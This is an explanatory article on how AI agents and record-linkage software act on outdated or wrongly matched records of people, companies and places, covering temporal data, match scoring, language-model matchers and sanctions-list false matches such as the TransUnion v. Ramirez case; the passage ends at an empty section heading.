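# Keeping AI agents from acting on outdated records of people, organisations and places

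## Why a correct record can lead to a wrong decision

An outdated record is a stored description of a person, organisation or place that was once accurate but no longer is. Organisations constantly act on such descriptions because looking something up is easier than checking in person. Software now does some of this work from start to finish, finding the record, reading it, and making the payment or sending the letter. The resulting mistakes are hard to spot by looking only at the database, because every field has a value and none of the entries contradict each other.

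The person, organisation or place that a record describes is the entity. A reference database is a store of records that other systems consult as authoritative. The UK's register of companies is one, and consumers, businesses, banks and credit reference agencies rely on it every day, according to Companies House's *Third progress report on the implementation and operation* (2026). (Companies House is the agency that keeps the register.)

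Record linkage, also known as entity resolution, means deciding which records refer to the same entity. This is easy when the records share a reliable identifier, such as a company number. Otherwise, the software has to compare names, addresses and dates, usually by computing a matching score. According to *Generalised regression estimation given imperfectly matched auxiliary data* (2020), errors in those fields produce false matches, which join records of different entities, and missed matches, which leave records of the same entity separate. Some of each is normal, and *Improved assessment of the accuracy of record linkage via an extended* (2020) calls perfect linkage very unlikely in practice.

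An AI agent is a system built on a language model that calls tools (a web search, a database query, a payment form) and takes actions over several steps. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent pursues its goals with little or no human oversight. Agent memory is the notes or facts that the agent stores and reads back later. According to *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026), its defining feature is that it outlasts a single inference step, meaning one run of the model from input to output. If an agent notes a customer's delivery address in March and uses the note in June, that note is agent memory.

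### One supplier and three failures

Orrin Valve Ltd, an invented company, sells valves to a pump manufacturer. In November 2019 its director, Ruth Calder, signed the manufacturer's supplier form, which listed her as director, her family as owners of all the shares, and Mill Lane in Leeds as the registered office. In December 2021 the family sold the company to a Danish group. On 11 November 2026 the registered office moved to Bradford, and on 26 November a new director replaced Calder. The manufacturer's AI purchasing agent works on Orrin's account on Friday 4 December 2026.

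Between January 2022 and February 2025, more than one in five UK companies changed their registered address and nearly 14% changed legal status, according to Moody's data in City AM's *Companies House reforms*. Only 2.34% changed ultimate ownership and 1.9% changed legal name. An address in a supplier file is therefore much more likely to be out of date than the company's name, though both look equally reliable.

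The agent's first task is to pay an invoice. The invoice has "Orrin Valve" at the top and no company number, and the matching software links it to Orrin Valve Services Ltd, an unrelated firm in Leeds that went into liquidation in the spring. Because of this false match, the agent freezes the payment. The record is true and up to date but describes the wrong company, so checking it against Orrin Valve Services would not reveal the problem.

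Next the agent sends a contract renewal for signature to Ruth Calder, who left Orrin eight days ago. The manufacturer's file still names her as director. So does the public register, because Orrin has not yet reported the change. Companies have 14 days to do so, according to the UK government's guidance *Running a limited company*. "Ruth Calder is the director" is a stale fact, meaning a recorded statement that was once true of the entity and no longer is. Nobody has typed anything wrong or broken a rule, and no better record exists for the agent to find.

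The last task is to send a formal notice about a faulty batch, and the notice has to go to the registered office. The agent sends it to Mill Lane, although the public register has shown Bradford for more than three weeks. The agent is reading a copy of the register that the manufacturer downloaded in early November, before the correction.

The old address is also a stale fact, so the last two failures overlap, but they differ in who has the information. When Calder leaves, only people at Orrin know, and someone would have to ask them. When the office moves, the new address is already public, but it doesn't get from one database to another. A missed match can cause the same problem within a single organisation. If the manufacturer lists Orrin twice, as "Orrin Valve Ltd" and "Orrin Valve Limited, Leeds", and nothing links the two entries, a clerk can correct one and leave the other unchanged.

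### The four dates of a fact

"How old is this record?" has several answers, because a recorded fact can carry four different dates. The manufacturer's supplier file still gives the Calder family as Orrin's owners. The four dates of that entry are these:

| Date | Meaning | Orrin's ownership entry |
|---|---|---|
| Valid period | The time during which the fact held in the world | Ended 10 December 2021 |
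| Observation date | The date of the evidence behind the entry | 18 November 2019, when Calder signed the form |
| Recording date | The date on which someone entered the fact in the database | 6 January 2020 |
| Review date | The date on which someone last looked at the record, with or without new evidence | 27 November 2026 |

On 27 November an employee working through the annual supplier check opened Orrin's entry, saw nothing odd and ticked "reviewed, no change". The employee did this in good faith, because the entry looked the way a supplier entry should. A week later the agent found an ownership entry with a review date seven days old, but the form supporting it was more than seven years old and the ownership information had expired almost five years earlier.

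*Transaction time models in multi-state life insurance* (2022) credits Snodgrass and Ahn (1985) with distinguishing two of these dates: valid time, when something happens in reality, and transaction time, when the database stores it. Both are necessary because the facts on a given date can differ from what was on file. In January 2022, the Danish group owned Orrin, but the manufacturer's file showed the Calder family as owner. Anyone judging whether a past decision was reasonable at the time needs to know what the file showed then. Many systems cannot supply this because in most relational databases a new value replaces the old one, as *Conceptual Temporal Modeling Applied to Databases* (2021) points out.

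The observation date gets less attention than it should. *Quality of Descriptive Information on Cultural Heritage Objects* (2026) gives the example of a museum inventory, whose data are more current the closer the inventory falls to a change in the holdings. If a curator types up a two-year-old inventory this morning, the entries get today's recording date but still describe the holdings as they were two years ago. The same paper also describes the problem of updating only some fields in a record. Once the manufacturer's file has the Bradford address, Orrin's entry will combine an office from 2026 with owners from 2019, though the company never had both at the same time.

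Review dates are the easiest to collect, and institutions rely on them. Every UK company must check its details on the register and file a confirmation statement at least once every 12 months, or risk a fine of up to £5,000, according to the *Running a limited company* guidance. When a member of the House of Lords asked in February 2026 how the government assesses the register's accuracy, the reply, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Companies House* (2026), listed filed confirmation statements as the measure of how up to date the register is. That measure counts companies that said their details were right. It is decent evidence, since a company is in a position to know, but it depends on somebody at the company checking. Companies House reported that accepted director changes rose to 18,500 in the week before identity checks became mandatory in November 2025, 68% more than a year earlier,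 and suggested that the new requirement had prompted people to review or update their details. Some of those changes had probably gone unreported for a while.

The global register of legal entity identifiers, codes that identify the parties to financial transactions, is a larger example. According to the *Q2 2026 Quarterly Business Report* (2026) from GLEIF, the foundation that oversees the register, companies and the organisations that issue the codes are expected to review and revalidate each record at least once a year. GLEIF's *LEI Data Quality Report July 2026* (2026) lists 1,187,480 of 3,390,204 records as lapsed, about 35%. "Lapsed" means only that the annual renewal is overdue, so many of those companies may not have changed. Some trade-reporting rules still accept a lapsed code for the other party to a trade, according to Mondaq.

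GLEIF also reports that 87.9% of the codes were "fully corroborated" at the end of June 2026, meaning that the issuer had compared the record with an official public source, such as a national company register. If this figure and the share of lapsed codes count the same population, at least a fifth of all records are both corroborated and lapsed. The official source can also be out of date, as the UK register is about Orrin's director, and comparing a record with that source cannot reveal this.

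### From the source to the action

A fact about Orrin can cause harm only after it has passed from a source to a register, a copy, a query and finally an action, and each handover takes time.

The source is whoever or whatever has the evidence, in this case Orrin itself. Facts go stale at this stage, in the gap between an event and the first report of it. The law allows 14 days to report a change of director. Many other facts, such as who answers the phone in accounts or what a warehouse holds, have no reporting deadline, so the gap has no upper limit.

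Companies House checks that a document is acceptable before registering it. This check takes three working days on average, according to a company law text from Oxford University Press, and people who search the register can see the document only from the day it is registered. Orrin applied to change its address on Friday 6 November, and the change appeared on Wednesday 11 November. Unusually, a registered office does not officially change until Companies House registers the new address. The register was therefore correct to list the Leeds office during those few days, even though the staff were in Bradford.

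Copies of the register can also be out of date. Companies House offers a free monthly snapshot of basic company data, which is complete to the end of the previous month and available within five working days after it. The snapshot that the manufacturer loaded in early November stops at 31 October, so it lacks the move to Bradford. The next may not arrive until Monday 7 December, three days after the agent sends its notice. Commercial copies can lag further because one supplier may get its data from another. nCino, which sells software to banks, said on a help page that changed company names took between two and seven weeks to pass from Companies House to the data firm Experian and then to nCino's customers, though nCino was preparing to switch from monthly to daily updates. The trade blog Company Record lists a real-time stream of changes alongside the daily and monthly files, so two firms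 that both "use Companies House data" may be looking at versions of the register a month apart.

When organisations copy records, they can miss corrections, and they tend to lose dates. *Improve3C* (2018) observes that timestamps are never complete or uniform when an organisation merges several sources. One source stores the date of the event, another stores the date of upload, and a third stores no date. The merged table has a single "updated" column, and after a year or two nobody remembers which date it holds.

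False matches can enter at two stages. While merging sources, the software can join Orrin's purchase history to the wrong company number and save the link for everyone who uses the record later. The agent can also introduce a false match at the query stage, by searching for "Orrin Valve" and taking the top result. By the final stage, the action, all three failures look alike. In each case the agent has a name, an address and an instruction, so it sends the letter.

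### When an agent replaces the clerk

Clerks have long sent letters to old addresses, but one difference with an agent is the number of records it can process. Company Record reports that Companies House lets each user of its automated look-up service make 600 requests every five minutes, which comes to 7,200 an hour. That is the register's limit, not the measured speed of any agent, but a clerk who spends five minutes on each supplier gets through only about a hundred in a working day. A clerk would have met a bad link once, and perhaps puzzled over it, but an agent can use it in thousands of decisions before anyone sees the first complaint.

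The clerk also knows things that aren't in any database. A clerk who rang Orrin on Monday heard the new director introduce himself, and one who has handled the account for years remembers the sale to the Danes. An agent has only the text in front of it and what the model learned in training, which is unlikely to include who manages a valve company in Leeds.

The text an agent retrieves often arrives without its date. Agents commonly use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database or the web and places what it finds in the model's input. A clerk viewing a record on screen sees the whole entry, with "form received 2019" in the corner. The model may receive only the sentence "The owners of Orrin Valve Ltd are the Calder family", in the present tense, because the search did not return the column containing the date. The search may also favour the wrong passage. Chao,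 Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *STALE* that standard retrieval ranks text by similarity of meaning over order in time. A 2019 form headed "Ownership of Orrin Valve" resembles a question about ownership more closely than a 2021 email about a dinner to welcome the new Danish colleagues, even though the email is the one that matters.

Models do not reliably make up for a missing date. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, found that agents assume by default that nothing has changed between messages, however much time has passed. Ahmed and colleagues (2026), as summarised in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), showed that outdated documents can also make a model give up a correct answer, and that larger models did better if told explicitly when the old evidence stops applying.

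Agent memory adds another copy to the chain, written by the agent itself. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes three memory operations. Formation picks out what seems useful from the agent's work and discards the rest. Evolution merges, revises and deletes existing memories. Retrieval brings some of them back when the agent chooses an action. Any of these operations can drop a date, most easily formation, when it reduces a page of search results to a line. Suppose that on 4 December the agent saves the note "Orrin Valve: registered office Mill Lane, Leeds". On Monday the new snapshot arrives and the manufacturer's copy of the register changes to Bradford. The agent's note still gives Mill Lane, and Companies House doesn't know the note exists.

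## How records are matched to a person, company or place

The invoice from Orrin Valve had no company number, so the manufacturer's software had to work out who sent it and matched it to the wrong company. Record linkage software usually makes such a decision in six steps. It standardises the fields, groups records that might belong together, compares them in pairs, scores each pair, decides which scores are high enough to link the pair, and gathers the linked records into clusters, one for each entity. The passage of time can cause errors at almost every step, and the standard methods mostly don't account for it.

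### From raw fields to pairs

Standardising removes differences that mean nothing. "Orrin Valve Ltd" and "ORRIN VALVE LIMITED" become the same string, and all dates take one format. Software that handles personal names may also replace them with codes for how they sound. Soundex, a code from the early twentieth century that helps people search US census records, turns Smith, Smyth and Smythe alike into S530. Such codes can erase real differences too. One version of a later scheme, NYSIIS, makes John and James a perfect match, as Bailey, Cole and colleagues (2020) mention in *How Well Do Automated Linking Methods Perform?*

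Two files with a million records each form a trillion possible pairs, far too many to compare. The software therefore uses blocking, which means it sorts records into blocks, by postcode or by the first letters of the surname, and compares only records in the same block. It never scores a pair split between two blocks, however well their other details match. Historians who searched the US census by hand had the same problem. According to Bailey and colleagues, they looked for each person in the same area in the next census, so they missed people who had moved or changed their names. Blocking by postcode would likewise miss Orrin after its move to Bradford. Blocking on something permanent, such as a person's place of birth, avoids this.

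Fields often differ between records of the same subject, even when hardly any time has passed. Census takers counted St. Louis twice in 1880, and nearly 46% of first names did not match exactly between the two counts. In Ancestry.com's and FamilySearch's transcriptions of the 1940 census, the last name differs in 25% of records. Most software therefore measures how similar two values are instead of requiring an exact match. The Levenshtein distance, for example, is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one string into the other.

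### The Fellegi-Sunter score

In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published a method for turning these comparisons into a decision, building on 1959 work by Newcombe and colleagues. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (2020) describes their method as the most widely used approach to record linkage.

For each field, m is the probability that the field agrees when both records belong to the same entity. It is below 1 because of typing errors, variant spellings and real changes. The probability that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different entities is u. A field that agrees adds log₂(m/u) to the pair's score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u)), which is normally negative. Because the logarithm is to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds that the records belong to the same entity.

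The table uses invented but plausible values for records of people.

| Field | m | u | Score if it agrees | Score if it disagrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 0.95 | 0.001 | +9.9 | −4.3 |
| Year of birth | 0.96 | 0.015 | +6.0 | −4.6 |
| Address, when nobody has moved | 0.9 | 0.001 | +9.8 | −3.3 |
| Address, when half of all people have moved | 0.45 | 0.001 | +8.8 | −0.9 |

Suppose an insurer has a 2019 record of a Ruth Calder, born in 1968, who lives in Leeds. In 2026 it receives an application from a Ruth Calder, born in 1968, who lives in Harrogate. The name adds 9.9 points and the year of birth adds 6.0. With the usual value of m for addresses, the different address subtracts 3.3, for a total of 12.6.

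The software compares this total with two thresholds. In this example, it links pairs that score 14 or more, rejects pairs that score below 6, and sends the rest, including Calder's two records, to a clerk.

But the records are seven years apart. If half of all people move house in that time, the address can agree only for the half who stayed, so m falls from 0.9 to 0.45. A different address is then only weak evidence against a match and should lower the score by 0.9 points, because log₂(0.55/0.999) is about −0.9. The total becomes 15.0, and the software links the records without human review. If one in a thousand candidate pairs is a true match, the old score corresponds to a match probability of about 86% and the corrected score to about 97%.

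The correction for house moves helps the software find people who have moved, but it also makes the software more likely to mistake a stranger for one of them. A different Ruth Calder, also born in 1968, who has lived in Harrogate all her life, gets the same 15.0.

Few systems would make the correction, because they estimate one m per field for the whole file. The usual tool, according to *Analysis of Linked Files* (2024), is the expectation-maximisation algorithm, which needs no examples of correct links. It starts with guesses for m and u, calculates how likely each pair is to be a match, uses those results to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates barely change. If the records in some pairs are a week apart and those in others ten years apart, the resulting m is an average, so a different address counts too heavily against pairs with a long gap and too lightly against pairs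 with a short one.

Fellegi and Sunter also proved that, among all rules that keep two error rates within chosen limits, theirs leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk. The two rates are the share of pairs of different entities that the software links and the share of pairs of the same entity that it rejects. *Probabilistic Record Linkage and Deduplication after Indexing, Blocking, and Filtering* (2016) explains how to derive the thresholds from these limits. The software ranks every possible pattern of agreement by its score. It adds up the u-probabilities from the highest score down until they reach the permitted rate of false matches, and the m-probabilities from the lowest score up until they reach the permitted rate of missed matches. The proof assumes that m and u are known, but most organisations have only estimates. *Analysis of Linked Files* calls the choice of thresholds subjective,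 since people usually settle it by looking through sample pairs or trying several values.

The model also assumes that agreement on one field is independent of agreement on another, both among pairs of records that match and among pairs that don't. This assumption can fail over time because one event may change several fields. A woman who marries and moves may change her surname, address and phone number within a month, and the software will count these changes as three separate pieces of evidence against a match. More complicated versions of the model can represent such dependence.

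### Decay for disagreement and for agreement

*Linking Temporal Records* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2011) includes the time between two records in their match score. For each field, it defines two quantities that grow with that time.

Disagreement decay is the probability that an entity's value for an attribute, such as its address, changes in the time between two records. When this probability is high, as for an address after twenty years, a difference is only weak evidence that the records describe different entities. Agreement decay is the probability that two different entities share a value within that time. Phone companies reassign old numbers, and a new business can take the name of a dissolved one, so a shared number or name is weaker evidence of a match between records from 1996 and 2026 than between two records from this week. *A Time Machine for Information* (Dong, Kementsietsidis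 and Tan, 2016) gives the example of an eighteenth-century philosopher and a present-day politician who are both called Adam Smith.

The software learns disagreement decay from records that people have already linked correctly. It lists how long each value lasted. Some of these spells ended in a change, and others were still running at the last record, so only their minimum length is known. For a gap of t years, the decay is

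(completed spells of t years or less) ÷ (all completed spells + unfinished spells of at least t years).

Li and colleagues give a small example using researchers and their employers. Two completed spells with an employer lasted four and five years, and three unfinished ones had reached one, two and three years. No completed spell lasted three years or less, so the decay is 0 up to three years. At four years, one of the two completed spells has ended, so the decay is 0.5. At five years both have ended, so it is 1. The calculation leaves out unfinished spells shorter than the period being measured, because nobody knows whether they would have lasted that long.

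The decays then change how much each field counts. Li and colleagues score a pair of records with a weighted average of field similarities between 0 and 1, rather than with Fellegi-Sunter weights. In one example, two records five years apart have very similar names (0.9) and different employers (0). With equal weights the score is 0.45, below the threshold of 0.8. If the employer field has a disagreement decay of 0.9, its weight falls to 0.1, while the name keeps a weight of 0.95. The score becomes (0.95 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0) ÷ 1.05, or 0.81, and the records match.

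The same example shows what can go wrong. It has twelve publications by three people. One is a Xin Dong who published from a polytechnic in 1991. Another is Xin Luna Dong, a co-author of the paper, who moved from the University of Washington to AT&T Labs. The third is Dong Xin, who moved from the University of Illinois to Microsoft Research. Once the software discounts old differences of employer, every later record looks similar to the one from 1991, and it merges all three careers. In tests on patent records, adding decay to an ordinary method greatly increased recall, the share of true matches that the software finds, but precision dropped sharply. (Precision is the share of its links that are correct.)

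### How one false match spreads

Clustering, the last step, merges the three careers. A simple clustering rule groups records A, B and C together if A matches B and B matches C, even if A and C look nothing alike. Li and colleagues' test data include 36 records of one researcher and 29 of another. Under this rule, a single false match between the two groups would produce 36 × 29 = 1,044 false pairs.

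The Fellegi-Sunter model does not flag this because it scores each pair separately. *New Methods for Small Area Estimation with Linkage Uncertainty* (2017) points out that the pairs depend on each other. If record A1 matches both B1 and B2, and A2 matches B1, those matches often already determine whether A2 matches B2.

After an analyst merges two records, a system can automatically merge related records. Smith, Sesodia and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *OpenSanctions Pairs*, a set of 755,540 labelled pairs from OpenSanctions, an organisation that combines sanctions lists, company registers and lists of public officials. When an analyst merges two records of a politician, the system also merges the matching records of the offices held. About a third of the pairs in the set came from these automatic merges. They save a lot of work, but if the analyst mistakenly merges two different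 people, the system also wrongly merges the records of their offices.

A false match can also cause missed matches. In another version of Li and colleagues' example, the software goes through the publications in date order and assigns each one immediately. A 2009 paper by Dong Xin lists his old Illinois affiliation, although he had already moved to Microsoft. The paper doesn't fit his recent Microsoft record, so the software attaches it to Xin Luna Dong. She now seems to have moved to Illinois, so her real papers from AT&T no longer fit her cluster and the software puts them in a new one.

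Li and colleagues address this by delaying the decision and then revisiting it. Their best method, adjusted binding, compares each record with clusters that begin later as well as earlier, and moves records between clusters until the result stops changing or alternates between similar answers. It also uses the records' timing. Two sets of papers listing different employers probably belong to two people if they alternate over several years, but if one set stops in 2007 and the other starts in 2009, they could easily belong to one person who changed jobs.

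The full method improved the F-measure (F1), which combines precision and recall, by 11% to 27% over standard methods on 1,871 patent records of 359 inventors, from 1978 to 2003. On 72 publications by people with variants of the name Xin Dong, the improvement was 37% to 43%. On 302 publications by 18 people called Wei Wang, precision was 0.98 and recall 0.97.

Those last figures overstate how well the method handles change. The 18 people had ten changes of affiliation between them, and the method recognised only five. Most records in the set belong to people who had not changed affiliation, so missing the other five barely lowered the overall scores. The experiments also provide little evidence about reassigned phone numbers or reused company names, because agreement decay was close to zero for both fields in the patent data. Li and colleagues used the same decays for the publications and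 report that agreement decay made little difference.

In *Tracking Entities in the Dynamic World*, Chiang, Doan and Naughton (2014) reversed the order of the steps. Their method first clusters records as if entities never changed, which produces small, fairly reliable groups, and then identifies groups that could be the same entity before and after a change. It was about as accurate as the best earlier methods and roughly ten times faster. Speed matters because the early tests were so small. According to *Developing a Temporal Bibliographic Data Set for Entity Resolution*, Chiang and colleagues used 100,000 publication records, while the largest publication set Li and colleagues tried had 738.

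### How often the links are wrong

Bailey and colleagues ran the most thorough of these checks on methods in actual use. They tested several widely used algorithms by trying to match the birth certificates of 42,869 boys from Ohio and North Carolina to the 1940 US census. They left out girls because women usually changed their surnames at marriage. Trained reviewers then judged disputed links in what the paper calls a police line-up, where they saw the algorithm's choice, the human choice and other close candidates without knowing which was which.

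The reviewers rejected between 15% and 37% of the links, depending on the algorithm. The algorithms also left 63% to 79% of the boys without a correct link, though that figure includes boys who had died or emigrated and so could not be found. Human linkers matched only 45% of the boys. To check that reviewer error didn't explain the rejections, Bailey and colleagues repeated the test on artificial data with known answers and on Civil War veterans whom genealogists had traced. False matches were somewhat rarer in these tests but still made up at least a tenth of the links.

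The number and accuracy of links depend heavily on the matching threshold. One algorithm linked 28% of the boys in its strict setting, and 15% of those links were false. In its looser setting it linked 46%, and 37% were false, so only about three in ten of the extra links were correct. If an organisation lowers its threshold to find more customers, most of the matches it adds may be to the wrong people.

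These records are old and have few fields, and an insurer in 2026 has more information to match on. Still, Bailey and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Massey in which similar methods produced 19% to 23% false matches on modern administrative data. The study used Social Security numbers to check the matches but not to make them, and Orrin's invoice had no such number either.

Matching errors affect some groups more than others. False matches were more common among boys whose parents had shorter names. Longer names were associated with more schooling and higher income in this period, so poorer families were probably mislinked more often. Some groups are also harder to link at all. One cautious project linking the 1870 and 1880 US censuses matched 12% of native-born white people, 6% of African Americans and 3% of white immigrants. Deaths and departures may explain part of that gap. But a system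 that fails to link a person's new record to the old one will keep using the old one, and immigrants were the most exposed to that problem in this project.

False matches can distort any use of the linked data. Bailey and colleagues estimated how closely sons' incomes follow their fathers'. A false match pairs a son with somebody else's father, which makes the two incomes look less related. According to the published abstract, linking problems weakened the estimated relationship by up to 29%. Once they removed the false matches, the differences between linking algorithms were no longer statistically significant, so in this case false matches did more harm than failures to link people.

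Some of the people who designed these algorithms are more optimistic. In *Automated Linking of Historical Data*, Abramitzky, Boustan and colleagues (2021) conclude that automated methods perform well and that several produce fewer than 5% false matches. They also find that stricter settings reduce false matches but miss more true ones. Strict settings therefore explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, since even the strictest setting in the birth certificate test produced 15% false matches. The data also matter, as Bailey and colleagues got quite different error rates from the same algorithm on different sets of records. They warn against generalising from their numbers, so an organisation that wants to know its own error rate has to check a sample of its own links.

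### Language models as matchers

A language model can compare two records as text and predict whether they describe the same entity, without using m or u. Peeters, Steiner and Bizer (2023) tested this in *Entity Matching using Large Language Models*. According to Smith and colleagues, they found that language models are more robust on unfamiliar entities than older neural matchers. Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2024) then showed, in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for Entity Matching*, that small models can perform about as well as large ones after extra training on the task, at much lower cost.

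Smith and colleagues recently ran a difficult test, using pairs of records from 293 sources with many missing fields and several alphabets. As part of their normal work, analysts at OpenSanctions had already judged whether the records in each pair matched. OpenSanctions' existing matcher, which computes a score from 18 measures of similarity, reached an F1 of 91.3%. The best language model, GPT-4o, reached 99.0%. Always answering "same entity" would have scored 87%, about four points below the existing matcher.

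The difference is largest in false matches. About 16% of the pairs that the older matcher accepted were wrong, compared with 1.2% for GPT-4o. In one case, the older matcher gave a score of 0.98, almost the maximum, to two men with the same name on a Pakistani list, although their identity numbers and fathers' names differed. OpenSanctions deliberately sets that matcher's threshold low because analysts check the results, so the comparison isn't quite fair. The automatic merges, where the answer is always yes, also raise every method's score. Even so, language models are clearly good at matching records. The newest ones in the test date from late 2025.

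These models are too slow to replace blocking. One of the open models took about 70 seconds per pair. At that rate, a million pairs processed one after another would take more than two years.

Some models rejected true matches because of small errors in the records, such as a date that was off by one. When Claude Opus 4.5 declared a match, it was right about 99% of the time, but it missed about 8% of the true matches. The instructions, which may have contributed, were to look for conflicts, including "different dates, conflicting IDs, incompatible attributes", and to answer "same entity" if there were none. They allowed for differences in spelling and missing fields but included nothing about the time between records. A model that followed them literally could fail to match Ruth Calder's two records because she had moved from Leeds to Harrogate.

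We don't know whether models do this, because none of these language model tests varies the age of the records. Many of the older benchmarks consist of product listings, and products don't change address as people do. Smith and colleagues could probably test this with the data they already have. They publish the date each entity entered the OpenSanctions database, between 2019 and 2025, so someone could sort the pairs by the gap between the dates and see whether accuracy falls as the gap widens. The test would be rough, since these are recording dates and the original lists are typically older. A better test would take true pairs, change the address or employer on one side, and check whether the model answers differently when told the records are one month apart or ten years apart, as a good matcher should.

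### A correct match with an outdated fact

Suppose a physiotherapy clinic takes over Orrin's old building in Mill Lane. The manufacturer still has a site record for the building with its address, its map coordinates and the note "valve workshop, solvents stored at rear". An AI agent arranging a collection of empty solvent drums looks up the address and finds this record. Every identifying field agrees, and the match is correct because it is the same building, but the note is out of date, so the lorry goes to a clinic that has no drums to collect.

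Better linkage could not have prevented this, because the match score measures whether two records refer to the same entity, and a building keeps its address and coordinates when its occupant leaves. Similarly, Li and colleagues' best method assigned Dong Xin's 2009 paper to the right person, but the paper still listed an employer he had left.

Temporal linkage can make the outdated fact harder to notice. Suppose the manufacturer later receives a second record of the building, with the clinic as occupant. Ordinary software would count the different occupants against a match and might send the pair to a clerk, who would see that something had changed. Software with disagreement decay treats a change of occupant as normal after several years and merges the records without alerting anyone. The merge is correct, since both records describe the same building, but the software still has to choose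 which occupant to show. Dong and colleagues discuss a simple rule of preferring the information that became known later, but warn that the recording date is a poor guide to when that was. If an employee types in an old paper form for the Mill Lane workshop a week after the clinic's record arrives, a rule based on recording dates will show the workshop as the occupant again.

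## False matches and outdated entries on sanctions lists and terrorist watchlists

A sanctions list names people and organisations that businesses must not deal with. A terrorist watchlist names known or suspected terrorists so that border officers and police can recognise them. Either list can harm people when software mistakes them for someone on it, or when their entry stays on it after the reason for it has gone.

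The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, studied both false matches and outdated entries in *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006). The GAO called people "misidentified" if they matched an entry but turned out to be somebody else, according to Global Issues' *Thousands Wrongly on Terror List*. It called people "mistakenly listed" if they had been added by mistake or should have been removed because of later events.

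### How a name becomes an alert

The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) publishes the main American sanctions lists, with names, aliases, addresses and other details. Banks compare these with the details of their customers and of the people sending and receiving payments. Because spellings vary, banks often use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar the details are. According to *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?* (Allen and Hatfield, 2025), the software usually raises an alert if a score, typically from 0 to 100, exceeds the bank's threshold, and an employee then reviews the case by hand while the payment or application waits.

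If a customer is called Cortez and the list has a Cortes, one letter in six differs, so a similarity score based on Levenshtein distance is 83. That triggers an alert at a bank with a threshold of 80, but not at one with a threshold of 85. Other methods give less weight to different kinds of mismatch. Jaro-Winkler gives more weight to the start of a name, and token sort puts the words in alphabetical order before comparing them, so "Calder Ruth" and "Ruth Calder" score 100. OFAC's search tool combines edit distance, Jaro-Winkler and a code for how names sound.

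Banks have a reason to keep the match threshold low. They may have to pay a penalty if they miss a listed customer, whereas they lose some staff time and perhaps the customer's goodwill if they stop the wrong one.

### Ten listed customers in a million

Suppose a bank has one million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. Its software catches all ten and wrongly matches only 0.1% of the others. That produces about 1,000 false alerts, so only about 1% of the alerts are correct. An employee who spends ten minutes on each alert will need about 168 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check them all. Software that refused every customer with an alert would turn away about 100 unlisted customers for every listed one.

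The ratio is poor because listed customers are so rare. Even if the bank cut its false match rate to 0.01%, it would have 100 false alerts for ten true ones. Checking a second piece of evidence, such as year of birth, helps much more. In the earlier record linkage example, two different people shared a year of birth by coincidence 1.5% of the time. At that rate, also requiring the year of birth to match would cut the bank's 1,000 false alerts to about 15. This works only when the list gives a year of birth and both records have it right.

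### Sergio Ramirez buys a car

On 27 February 2011, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple chose a car and agreed a price, the dealership ran a credit check. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, supplied a report on Ramirez with an alert that his name matched one in the OFAC database. The salesman said that Ramirez was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

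TransUnion had sold these alerts since 2002. The software compared only first and last names, as the US Supreme Court explains in *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). According to the Ninth Circuit's earlier opinion, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (2020), the credit report the dealer received named the two listed men. Sergio Humberto Ramirez Aguirre was born in 1951, and Sergio Alberto Cedula Ramirez Rivera was born in the 1960s (the list did not give the last digit of the year). The customer was Sergio L. Ramirez, born in 1976. Comparing the full names and birth dates would have cleared him, but the salesman refused to look into it further.

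When Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file, the company sent him a copy that omitted the alert. It then sent a separate letter identifying him as a potential match, without instructions for disputing it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he asked in writing.

TransUnion already used stricter matching for tax liens and bankruptcies, requiring at least one further detail, such as an address or date of birth. It had also lost a similar case, brought in 2005 by Sandra Cortez, another car buyer. In 2010 a federal appeal court upheld the verdict in her favour and suggested that TransUnion could have compared birth dates. That October, OFAC officials wrote to the company to complain about the lack of "rudimentary checks". TransUnion changed the wording from "match" to "potential match" and began to require identical names, so that Cortez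 no longer matched Cortes. According to the Ninth Circuit, this cut the false-positive rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. If those are shares of all the consumers it checked, 0.5% is still 5,000 false alerts per million people. TransUnion presented no data showing that any of its alerts had ever been correct.

Ramirez sued on behalf of himself and 8,184 other people who had received the same kind of letter between January and July 2011. A jury awarded each of them about $7,300, more than $60 million in total, and the Ninth Circuit reduced this to about $40 million. The main question before the Supreme Court was which of the 8,185 people had suffered a harm that entitled them to sue for damages in federal court. During those seven months, TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to potential creditors. The other 6,332 had misleading alerts in their files, but TransUnion had not sent those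 files to any creditor in that period.

The Court ruled five to four that only the 1,853 could claim damages over the accuracy of the alerts. Their harm was close to defamation, which requires someone to publish a damaging statement to a third party. The Court rejected TransUnion's argument that "potential match" was literally true, reasoning that calling someone a potential terrorist was close enough to calling them a terrorist. It compared the alerts in the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that the writer keeps in a desk drawer.

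Those 6,332 people argued that TransUnion could have sent out their files at any time. The Supreme Court accepted that a serious and imminent risk can justify an order to prevent the harm. To win damages, however, people must show that the risk came true or caused a separate injury, such as distress. The plaintiffs had not shown that these people knew about the alerts. The Court assumed that TransUnion had broken the law on accuracy and asked only who had been harmed, so the ruling did not approve the matching.

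The desk drawer comparison suits a paper file better than a database that lenders query all day. TransUnion sent about 23% of the flagged files to creditors in seven months. The plaintiffs pointed out that their claim covered 46 months. If every file had faced the same risk over that whole period, about four in five would have gone to a creditor. The true share was probably lower, because some people apply for credit often and others hardly ever do. Even so, an organisation that finds a false match in its files shouldn't assume that the match will stay unused.

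### The developer that Apple's software missed

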